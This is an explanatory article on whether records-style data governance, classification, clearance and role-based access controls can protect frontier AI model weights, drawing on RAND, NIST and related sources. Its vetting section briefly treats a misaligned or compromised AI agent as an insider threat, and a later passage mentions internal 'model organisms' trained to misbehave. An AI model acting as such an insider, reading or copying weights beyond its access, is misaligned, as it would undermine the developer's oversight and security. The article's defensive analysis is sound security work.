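# Data governance controls and access to AI model weights

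## Data governance, model weights and the question of transfer

Data governance is an organisation's rules for who owns, labels, reads, changes, keeps and deletes its data, and the means of enforcing those rules. Hospitals, banks and government departments built such rules for records such as patient files, account histories and tax returns. Companies that develop artificial intelligence also need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and encode what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier model (a model that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) has, for most purposes, the model itself. How well rules made for records can protect weights varies from rule to rule.

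When a hospital clerk opens a patient's file to correct an address, the records system checks that the clerk's job includes such work, displays the file, and logs the clerk's name, the file and the time. If the clerk had no legitimate reason to open it, a reviewer may find the entry later, and the harm is the exposure of one patient. When an engineer at an AI company opens a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, the storage system can follow the same steps and write an almost identical log entry. But the engineer learns almost nothing by looking at the numbers, may not have needed to see them at all, and could leave with a copy of the whole product of the company's work.

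### What a data governance framework contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the guidance in this field. Its glossary entry for *data governance* says that a governance model establishes who has authority over an enterprise's data and how the enterprise makes decisions about them. A 2023 NIST draft, *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues), distinguishes governance, which sets policy and assigns responsibility, from data management, which carries out that policy from the time the organisation identifies a data asset until it disposes of it.

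In most organisations, the framework has five parts. Each data asset has an owner, a person or office that answers for it and decides who may have it. Staff or software give the asset a label, such as "protected health information" or "financial records". Access rules state which people and programs may open assets with that label, audit logs record who did what to which data and when, and a retention schedule sets how long the organisation keeps each kind of data before destroying it. The label connects the other parts, because it carries protection requirements that apply wherever the asset goes. Newhouse and colleagues, for example, describe one label with four requirements: encrypt the asset in storage and in transit, detect tampering, admit only members of one group, and keep the asset for at least two years after acquiring it.

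Organisations told NIST (2024) that data governance lacks uniformity in practice and that some of them handle it ad hoc, with unclear responsibilities. They said this during consultations on the *Data Governance and Management Profile*, a guide to using NIST's privacy, cybersecurity and AI frameworks together. As of June 2026, the schedule for the guide still had no date for a first public draft. NIST is further along on labelling. Its *Data Classification Practices* (2026), a draft from February, demonstrates how to discover and label unstructured data.

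A governance framework differs from a catalogue of security controls, though the two depend on each other. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of numbered controls grouped into families. The access control family includes access enforcement (AC-3), with role-based access and dual authorisation among its optional enhancements, and least privilege (AC-6), which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The audit family covers which events to log (AU-2) and how long to keep the logs (AU-11). The catalogue is deliberately general and leaves some details to each organisation. For example, control PM-23, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PM-23 Data Governance Body*, calls for a governing body for an organisation's data but leaves the organisation to define that body's roles and responsibilities. Much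 of data governance consists of deciding such details.

In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require hospitals to control access to electronic health information and to record activity in the systems that hold it, but leave them considerable choice over the technology. According to IEEE's *Data Governance* overview, governance programmes translate legal requirements into operational controls. A log entry recording a hospital clerk's access therefore results from a legal duty to record access, a catalogue entry that describes how to log, and a hospital policy that names who reviews the log.

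HIPAA imposes duties because a record concerns an identifiable patient. A model checkpoint usually does not concern any particular person, so a developer needs a different reason to label one.

### Weights, checkpoints and training data

A model's weights are the numbers used in the long series of arithmetic operations that turn an input into an output. They are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US policy research organisation RAND estimated that frontier models were in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, occupy two terabytes. By comparison, a patient's file is usually small enough to email unless it contains many scans.

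RAND focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. Reproducing them takes the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into the original, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs far less to misuse stolen weights. The requirements are the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

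*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares weights with a developer's know-how. Whoever obtains a stolen weight file can deploy its capability immediately, without further research. Know-how is more valuable over several generations of models, but only to someone with the computing power, data and staff to apply it. It is also much harder to guard, because it sits in code, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights are files in well-defined locations. Weights are therefore fairly well suited to record-keeping controls, since an organisation can, at least in principle, list every copy and name an owner for each.

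Several kinds of work touch those files:

- Training creates the weights. Software adjusts them over and over and saves a checkpoint at intervals.
- Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training on narrower data. It starts from existing weights and produces a new version.
- Inference is the running of a model to get outputs. A server loads the weights into the memory of its chips, and the outputs leave the server while the weights stay.
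- Evaluation is mostly inference on test questions, though some evaluators also fine-tune a model to find out what it could be made to do.
- Interpretability research looks at the computation inside the model. Researchers record intermediate values as the model runs, and sometimes inspect or edit the weights directly.

Developers continue to change a model's weights after initial training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements come increasingly from techniques applied at this later stage, including refining models for specific tasks. This refinement leaves a developer with more versions to store, and more people and programs with a reason to alter them. RAND also lists five places where weights need protection: the training environment, the research environment, internal deployment, public deployment through a programming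 interface (an API), and deployment on another organisation's premises. In nearly all of them, a program loads the weights and no person needs to see the values, so RAND favours software interfaces that resist copying.

Training data are a different asset from model weights, although one company holds both and they can be similar in size (GPT-4's training data were rumoured to exceed ten terabytes). They consist of separate items, mostly documents, each with a source and perhaps a licence or a person it describes. Staff can open, label or delete each item. Newhouse and colleagues say that one benefit of classification is that it captures where the data used by large language models came from, so ordinary data governance already covers the origin of training data. They also observe that using data can create new assets by aggregation, as when someone joins several tables into one. Training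 looks like an extreme case of aggregation, since it turns a vast number of documents into one set of numbers. It differs in that rows remain visible in a merged table, while nobody can open a checkpoint and point to the part that came from a given document.

Training data and model weights also differ in exclusivity. RAND notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A competitor can do the same, though not for data that a developer commissions or collects from its own users. The weights of an unreleased model remain solely under the developer's control until someone releases or leaks them.

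### Security objectives and permissions

Security specialists divide protection into three objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorised people obtain the data. Integrity, in the definition IEEE takes from NIST, means that nobody has altered the data without authority since their creation. Organisations usually protect it with checksums, transaction logs and limits on who can write to the data. Availability means that authorised people can access the data when they need them. A hospital loses confidentiality when a diagnosis leaks, integrity when someone alters a dosage without authority, and availability when the records system is down as an ambulance arrives. For an AI developer, the matching failures are a stolen checkpoint, a model whose behaviour someone has secretly changed, and servers that cannot load the weights.

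The objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability conflict. A checkpoint would be safest on a machine with no network connection, but customers expect to reach the model online at all times, and RAND treats that expectation as a constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its weights. RAND's two reports deal with confidentiality and largely leave out integrity and availability. A developer could therefore meet a demanding RAND security level and still have shown little about whether an employee could tamper with a model.

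Objectives describe what can go wrong, and permissions describe what a given person or program may do. The clerk and the engineer differ in their permissions.

| Permission | A patient's file | A checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The clerk sees the contents, which is the point of opening the file | A person or program obtains the weight values themselves (a raw read) |
| Use | The clerk acts on what the file contains, so use requires reading | A person sends inputs to the model and receives outputs, without receiving the weights |
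| Change | The clerk edits a field, and a colleague can see what changed | Training or fine-tuning writes new values, whose effect shows only when someone runs the model |
| Copy | The clerk prints, photographs or remembers the contents | A duplicate file works as well as the original on any suitable hardware |

A records system can often treat reading and using as a single permission, since nobody can act on a diagnosis without knowing it. But people can use a model without having access to its weights, and most users of frontier models never receive them. According to NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, people who hold a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines without sharing data with the developer, which is an advantage in healthcare and finance. NTIA adds that the developer is then less able to monitor misuse than if they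 used the model through an API or a website.

Copying should have its own row because administrators often grant it implicitly. Anyone with raw read access to data can in practice also copy it, unless some other mechanism stops the data from leaving.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should stop.

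| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
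| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and had experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. They then generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it addresses. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about the two strongest, so SL4 and SL5 are less well supported. RAND's wording partly reflects this, since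 it says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND offers the lists of measures as benchmarks and says it does not intend them as a compliance standard.

The clerk and the engineer are both insiders, and insiders first appear on this scale in OC3. RAND states that SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Yet standard data governance controls such as least privilege and an access log are already in the SL1 benchmark, and logging of all sensitive interactions with weights is in SL2. A company could have all of these controls, much as a well-run hospital does, and by RAND's assessment still not be protected against its own staff. Among other measures, SL3 adds approval by more than one person for sensitive interactions and a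 sharp cut in the number of people with access.

The scale is more than two years old but remains the common vocabulary. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions unchanged and extended them to know-how. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", where they needed to distinguish them from the levels for know-how. RAND had also designed the levels to fit the voluntary safety frameworks in which developers match precautions to a model's risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Control overlays, which adapt a general catalogue such as SP 800-53 to one kind of system, address the same problem through written standards.

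### The test of transfer

Every control assumes something about the asset it protects. Designers of controls for records rarely had to state these assumptions, because records nearly always satisfied them. To find out whether a control transfers to weights, one has to state what it assumes and check whether that is true of weights.

The four-part label that Newhouse and colleagues describe can be used to test whether data governance controls transfer to model weights. Encryption in storage works for a checkpoint as it does for any other file, at least until a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Tamper detection needs a settled version to compare against, so it works for a finished checkpoint but not for weights in the middle of training, which change at every step. Restricting access to a group makes sense for clerks, who need to see the contents in order to work. Most engineers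 only need to use the model, so the same rule would give many people unnecessary access to the raw weights. A minimum retention period helps when the main danger is losing the data too soon, as it often is with a patient's history, but keeping an old checkpoint that nobody needs mainly increases the risk of theft.

The comparison can also reveal protections that would not work for records. Hospital rules don't rely on files being large, since a cap on the amount of data leaving the network would hardly slow down a clerk who wanted to send out one patient's history. Such a cap would be more effective for a file of several terabytes, and RAND lists the size of frontier models among its working assumptions because it makes theft easier to notice or prevent.

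## Classifying data by harm, and clearing people to handle it

Classification labels an asset by the harm that would follow if someone disclosed, altered or destroyed it. Whoever assigns the label has to know what the asset is and be able to judge the damage in advance. A hospital can do this for a patient's file because it has handled thousands like it, but an AI developer often has to label a model's weights before anyone knows what the model can do.

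### Scoring harm

US federal agencies score harm using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. An agency first sorts its information into types, such as medical, financial or investigative information. For each type, it estimates how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would damage its operations, its assets or individuals, and chooses one of three levels:

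- **Low** means limited harm. The agency can still perform its primary functions, though noticeably less well, or someone suffers minor harm or a minor financial loss.
- **Moderate** means serious harm. The agency performs its functions much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means severe or catastrophic harm. The agency can no longer perform at least one primary function, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

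Each type of information therefore gets three scores. In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement body scores its investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for both integrity and availability. Information on a public website scores "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. The scores don't include how likely a breach is. Agencies assess that separately, using what they know about threats and vulnerabilities.

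A computer system's score for confidentiality, integrity or availability is the highest score of any information it holds. NIST calls this the high water mark and illustrates it with a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine administrative files. The readings need no secrecy but score high for integrity and availability, while the administrative files score low on all three. The system therefore scores low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise the confidentiality score to moderate, because an intruder could also learn how the system works.

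Under the high water mark, an AI developer that keeps final weights on the same computing cluster as text scraped from public websites has to rate the whole cluster high for confidentiality. People who only clean web text then have to work under the rules for weights. This is one reason to keep weights in a separate enclave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for RAND's highest security level, proposes enclaves that hold the weights and as little software as possible, inside a larger network where research can move faster.

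FIPS 199 doesn't cover information that the US government has classified for national security, and it is voluntary for private organisations. Its top level, "high", is so broad that it would include both a file that could get one informant killed and a model that could help an attacker kill thousands. NIST lets agencies add their own designators, and a developer with several dangerous models would probably need to do the same.

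### Clearances, and the rules that connect them to labels

A classification is a label on data, and a clearance is a label on a person that shows how far an organisation trusts them with data. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains how military and government systems compare the two. Each label combines a level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) with a set of categories, such as the names of projects. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. To read a document, a person needs a label that dominates the document's, so someone with top secret clearance for project A can read a secret document about project A but not one about project B.

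Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work that turned this practice into a mathematical model. In Sandhu's simplified version, *s* is a running program, *o* is a file or other container of information, λ gives the label of each, and ≥ means "dominates". The model has two rules:

- Under the simple security property, *s* can read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- Under the star property, *s* can write to *o* only if λ(*o*) ≥ λ(*s*).

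The simple security property stops programs from reading data above their clearance. The star property stops a program that can read secrets from writing to a less secret file. Sandhu illustrates the need for this with a user who edits a private file in a text editor supplied by a colleague. The editor secretly copies the file to a place where the colleague can read it, although the user has done nothing wrong. The model is based on the assumption that cleared people will not put secrets in public documents, but that the software they run might.

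Rules that apply to programs suit model weights, since programs do nearly all the reading. But serving a model to customers violates the star property. An inference server reads weights with a high label and writes its output to people with no clearance, so a developer that enforced the star property strictly could not offer its model to the public.

The model's theorists allowed for exceptions. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* describes "trusted subjects", which are exempt from the star property. Sandhu describes a sanitising program that reads secret material and releases only what is safe. An inference server fits either description. Its security then depends on whether its code prevents the weights from leaking, which the labels don't show.

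McLean mainly criticized a theorem that some computer scientists had treated as evidence that Bell and LaPadula's model was secure. He reversed the star property, so that programs could copy secrets into public files, and showed that the theorem still held. The theorem establishes only that a system that starts out meeting a definition of security, and never takes a step that violates it, will go on meeting it, even if the definition is a bad one. A developer could likewise enforce every label perfectly and still protect very little if it had put the wrong labels on its files.

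Programs can also leak information without writing to a file. In Sandhu's example, a secret program takes up a lot of memory, and an unclassified program detects this and reads it as a signal. He says such covert channels could leak several million bits per second on systems whose designers have done nothing to limit them. At five million bits per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about 37 days to leak, while a paragraph describing a new training method would take less than a thousandth of a second.

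### Labels for a developer's assets

A developer with an unreleased frontier model might score its assets roughly as follows. The scores are illustrative, since the harm depends on the model.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | High | High | Moderate | A thief gets the whole capability, and tampering reaches every user |
| Early checkpoint | High until tested | Moderate | Low | It may already be dangerous, but training can resume from another one |
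| Fine-tuning adapter | Depends on the base model | High | Low | It is useless alone but can change a model's behaviour |
| Compressed copy | High | High | Low | It keeps most of the capability in a smaller file |
| Training data | Low to high | High | Moderate | Public web text needs no secrecy, but patient notes do |
| Evaluation sets | Moderate | High | Low | Leaked questions can end up in training data and inflate scores |
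| Written research ideas | High | Low | Low | A competitor can apply them to many models |

A fine-tuning adapter is a small file of additional weights that adjusts the behaviour of a larger model, called its base. Someone who steals only the adapter gains little if the base is secret, but has a working model if the base is available to download. The right harm score for the adapter can therefore change when the developer releases the base. FIPS 199 scores each type of information separately, so a developer would have to track such dependencies itself.

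A compressed copy of a model should be classified at least as high as the original. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At half a byte per weight instead of two, a two-terabyte model takes up half a terabyte. The smaller copy is easier to steal and keeps most of the model's capability, but staff may underrate it because they think of it as a lesser version.

The harm from leaking an evaluation set depends on its contents. Leaked general-knowledge questions mainly make test results less reliable, but tests of whether a model can help with weapons may themselves contain hazardous material, so they need a higher score.

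Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's inputs and outputs among a developer's critical assets. Attackers can use inputs to plant hidden behaviour and outputs to train an imitation. A single output is rarely sensitive, but a few million together may be. Taking the maximum score misses this, because the maximum of a million low scores is still low. Someone would have to raise the score by hand, as the managers did in NIST's power plant example.

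### Why research ideas are harder to contain

Written research ideas need a label as much as weights do, but the label protects them less well. Labeling a document that describes a training method doesn't protect the same method in code or in its inventors' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a developer's know-how "algorithmic insights" and list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product.

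Information doesn't have to be large to be valuable, either. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Weights can't leak this way because a model can have a trillion of them, too many to say aloud. RAND's 2024 report also requires, from SL2 upwards, that weights stay on servers and off laptops. A company can't impose that rule on ideas, because its researchers have to discuss them, write them down and present them to one another.

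The study lists 44 ways of stealing insights. Six apply only to insights, including getting employees to talk, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts consulted judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, since some, such as exposed passwords and social engineering, depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The evidence is opinion from 20 specialists, who contributed through a workshop in May 2025 and related exchanges. RAND combined their yes-or-no judgments into a five-point scale. Their judgments are a reasonable guide to what worries security specialists, but they don't measure how often thefts happen.

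Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments for defence. These work like the categories in a military label. At their second level, teams need only limit sensitive research to the people who need it. The third level adds formal sensitivity labels, document-handling rules, file systems that enforce the labels, and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would hinder AI research because progress there often comes from combining ideas. Participants disagreed about whether such measures were worth the lost productivity, though those who stressed the loss generally accepted the need for security.

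Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may reveal compartmented work to people who aren't authorised to see it. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, an assistant that can read every compartment should answer only people cleared for all of them, which would make it useless to most of the staff. The alternative is to give each user's assistant no more access than that user has.

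### Labels that have to change

Most versions of Bell and LaPadula's model assume that labels stay fixed, a condition known as tranquility. McLean (1987) argued that a model that never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive. Testing, release and the arrival of better models each call for a new label on an AI model.

Training software saves checkpoints automatically, often long before anyone evaluates them. Thiergart and colleagues reserve their strictest protections for "covered models", which pass capability thresholds that the organisation sets. Someone has to test a checkpoint to find out whether it qualifies, and it needs protection until then. Sandhu's principle of assuming the worst about programs whose behaviour is unknown also works here. The developer can give each new checkpoint the label it expects the finished model to need, then lower it if the test results justify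 it. If the developer started with a low label and raised it later, anyone who had already copied the file would keep the copy. Starting with a high label requires more secure storage and causes delays, and the evaluators need clearance too.

A test that finds a dangerous capability justifies a high label, but a test that finds none may only mean that the evaluators didn't know how to elicit it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that cheap techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can let small teams amplify the capabilities of a public base model. An old checkpoint may therefore need a higher label after someone invents a new technique, even though its weights haven't changed.

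Open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, ends the need to keep them secret. Like NIST's public website, the file then rates "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, since users still need to know that their copy is genuine. The developer can't reverse the decision once others have copies. It also needs to check what else it is giving away, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. Earlier checkpoints and training data can keep their own labels. After a theft, by contrast, one group may have the file while everyone else still lacks it, so secrecy keeps much of its value.

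Keeping a model secret has less commercial value as better models appear. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power, and would have less reason to steal it. But an old model that can help someone build a weapon remains just as able to do so. The extra harm from one more copy falls substantially only once other people can easily obtain something comparable. A developer should therefore consider what is freely available, not just a file's age, before lowering its label.

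### Whether weights inherit the label of memorised records

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient notes that have a high confidentiality label. The hospital has to decide whether the weights should have the same label.

Sandhu describes a "join" operation that gives combined information a label covering everything that went into it. If someone merges salary records with medical records, the result belongs to both categories. He adds that a cautious designer assumes information flows from what a program reads to what it writes whenever it could. A training program reads the notes and writes the weights, so on that assumption the weights inherit the notes' label.

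Models sometimes memorise their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. But the cautious rule, which gives a model the label of its most sensitive training document, is too strict for general use. Nearly every large language model has trained on some personal information, so developers would have to label nearly all of them as sensitive, even those that retained none of it.

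European regulators have taken a less absolute approach. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. The opinion concerns data protection law and doesn't set security labels, but a hospital could adapt its test by treating the weights as inheriting the training data's label until attempts at extraction had failed convincingly. It could also remove identifying details before training, which reduces what the model can memorise.

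A label that a model inherits from its training data may need to restrict more people than a label based on the risk of theft. A developer worried about theft can keep the raw weights from almost everyone and still let the public query the model. But if a hospital's model has memorised patient notes, a member of the public might extract them by asking, so the hospital must also limit who can use it. A hospital's adapter for a public model may also need strict protection for the patients' sake, even if it has little commercial value. Categories help separate these risks. The adapter and a frontier developer's weights might both have a high level, but the adapter would belong to a patient-records category and the developer's weights to a weights category, and clearance for one would not give access to the other. Deleting a patient's data from a trained model is a further problem, and a harder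 one than labelling the model.

### Grading positions and vetting staff

Governments also classify jobs by the harm someone in them could do. The US regulation *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the eCFR, requires agency heads to assign each national security position one of three levels, based on how much damage its holder could do to national security. Whoever fills the position must pass an investigation.

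Thiergart and colleagues adapt this approach to private AI companies with five Sensitivity Levels, ranging from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. A company gives every position a level based on that position's access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. It reviews the levels each year and whenever a job changes significantly.

| Level | Screening | Monitoring | Obligations |
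|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Background disclosure | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure | More intensive | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | More intensive again | Travel notification, acknowledgement of dual-authorisation rules |
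| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Custodian protocols, restrictions after employment |

From SenL-3 upwards, each level adds to the obligations of the one below. The background disclosure, which Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", follows the US government's security clearance form but uses only sources that a private company can lawfully consult. Rescreening becomes only slightly more frequent at higher levels, going from every 18 months to every 13, and most of the extra scrutiny comes from interviews and monitoring. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring also triggers a new check. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

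Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They describe the framework as the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but call private vetting "inherently limited". The states that SL5 is meant to stop could recruit an employee or prepare a candidate whose background would pass any check a company could make. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also find planted employees hard to detect, and regard even government-style clearance as an imperfect defence. They would use compartments so that one such person could reach only part of what the company knows. Compartments help protect ideas, but a custodian who can copy a complete checkpoint can steal the model without access to any other compartment.

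Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. Some of that help may be coming. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support. According to the same article, officials had considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but left the ban out of an executive order that month because the industry objected. The ban would have excluded people by nationality instead of assessing them individually. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

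Vetting also assumes that whoever has access is a person. AI agents now do research and write code inside the companies that build them, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat. No one can check an agent's references or ask it to report foreign contacts. Bell and LaPadula's approach fits agents better because it limits what each program can read and write, without relying on trust in the program.

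### Legal limits on monitoring staff

A company that screens and monitors its employees must follow ordinary employment and privacy law. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as places where monitoring may be hard to carry out, and name three statutes, two of them Californian. The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees of larger businesses a right to know what information their employer collects about them and, with exceptions, to have it deleted. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports on a person's character and reputation. An employer that orders such a report from an outside agency must tell the employee and get written permission. If a company hired an agency to interview references for SenL-4 and SenL-5, those interviews could fall under this act.

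The third is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects fingerprints or face scans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend biometric locks for high-risk areas at their fourth level and above, so a data centre in Illinois would need a release from everyone who used such a lock. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. These laws therefore mostly regulate vetting and monitoring rather than forbid them, but they make covert collection risky and require different procedures in different places.

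Legal monitoring can also go wrong. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, which makes personnel records useful for spotting threats. It also warns of serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. Disgruntlement is a poor signal on its own, because an employee with a legitimate safety complaint may look much like one who plans to steal something. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers from their second level, before introducing behavioural monitoring at the third.

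California, where many frontier developers have their offices, also limits the duties a company can impose after employment. State law voids most agreements that prevent former employees from joining a competitor. A company can still require a departing custodian to keep its secrets, but it usually can't stop that person from taking a job where those secrets would be useful.

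## Roles, least privilege and the difference between using and reading weights

Vetting helps a developer decide whom to trust, and access control limits what each trusted person or program can do. An engineer who has passed every background check still doesn't need access to every file. Access control usually follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires limits the damage from accidents and errors, and leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege.

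How well least privilege works depends on how finely a system distinguishes between operations. An ordinary file system offers little more than read, write and execute permissions. A program has to read a checkpoint to run the model, so an engineer who starts that program from a personal account needs read permission. That permission also lets the engineer copy the weights, even if the administrator has applied least privilege correctly. To prevent this, the system needs a separate operation for running the model, and the program that reads the weights has to run under an account the engineer doesn't control.

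### The formal model

Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs and then gives jobs to people. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues set out the standard version in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001). It starts with a set of users *U* and a set of roles *R*, and adds four things:

- A permission is a pair (*op*, *obj*) of an operation and the object it acts on, such as (run, model 7) or (read, model 7). *P* is the set of all permissions.
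- The user assignment *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* lists which users hold which roles.
- The permission assignment *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* lists which permissions each role carries.
- A session *s* belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles that *UA* gives them. Call these active(*s*).

The system lets session *s* perform *op* on *obj* exactly when active(*s*) contains a role *r* such that ((*op*, *obj*), *r*) ∈ *PA*.

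Sessions let people work with fewer privileges than they hold. Suppose an engineer has two roles, evaluator and release manager, and only the release manager role permits copying checkpoints. She opens a session with the evaluator role alone to run some tests. If malicious software takes over that session and tries to copy model 7, the system blocks it, even though *UA* lists her as a release manager.

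Role-based access control doesn't specify how narrow a role should be. RAND's first security level requires only a small number of predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. With a single engineering role, every engineer gets all the access that any engineer needs. At SL2, the security team has to track which people, devices, services and processes can reach each resource, and remove permissions that nobody needs any longer. SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team to access sensitive assets. Narrower roles protect more but take more work to maintain, and administrators who fall behind tend to assign broad roles to stop complaints.

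### Two role tables

The tables below apply the model to a patient's record and to a frontier model's weights. The assignments are illustrative. "Deploy" means putting the asset into service for others, by sending a record to another organisation or making a model version available to users.

| Hospital role | Use | Raw read | Change | Copy | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | Yes | Yes, for current patients | Adds notes and orders | Prints when care requires it | Refers patients elsewhere |
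| Pharmacist | Yes | Medicines, allergies, test results | Medicines only | No | No |
| Billing clerk | Yes | Billing fields | Billing fields | No | Sends claims to insurers |
| Records administrator | No | Not needed, but often possible | Not needed, but often possible | Makes backups | No |

| Lab role | Use | Raw read | Change | Copy | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
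| Evaluator | Yes | No | Fine-tunes through a service | No | No |
| Interpretability researcher | Yes | Sometimes, in isolation | Temporary edits during an experiment | No | No |
| Training engineer | Yes | No | Starts approved training jobs | No | No |
| Release manager | Yes | No | No | With a second approver | With a second approver |
| Inference program | Runs the model | Yes | No | Only into chip memory | No |

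Everyone in the hospital table who uses the record has to read it, so a hospital applies least privilege by limiting which patients and which fields each person sees. In the lab table, only the interpretability researcher and the inference program read the weights. An AI developer can therefore restrict access much further than a hospital can, by not letting most roles read the weights at all.

A permission should also specify which version of a model it covers, because a developer keeps several versions of each. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists kinds that frontier companies run internally, including "helpful-only" models, which have no built-in safeguards, and "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A product engineer who may run the public version doesn't automatically need to run either of these, so (run, model 7) and (run, model 7 without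 safeguards) should be different permissions.

### Interfaces that replace a raw read

RAND prefers copy-resistant interfaces because few jobs need the weight values themselves. Under its benchmark for SL3 and above, even authorised users reach the weights only through such an interface. RAND offers three designs, which a security team can reject or add to.

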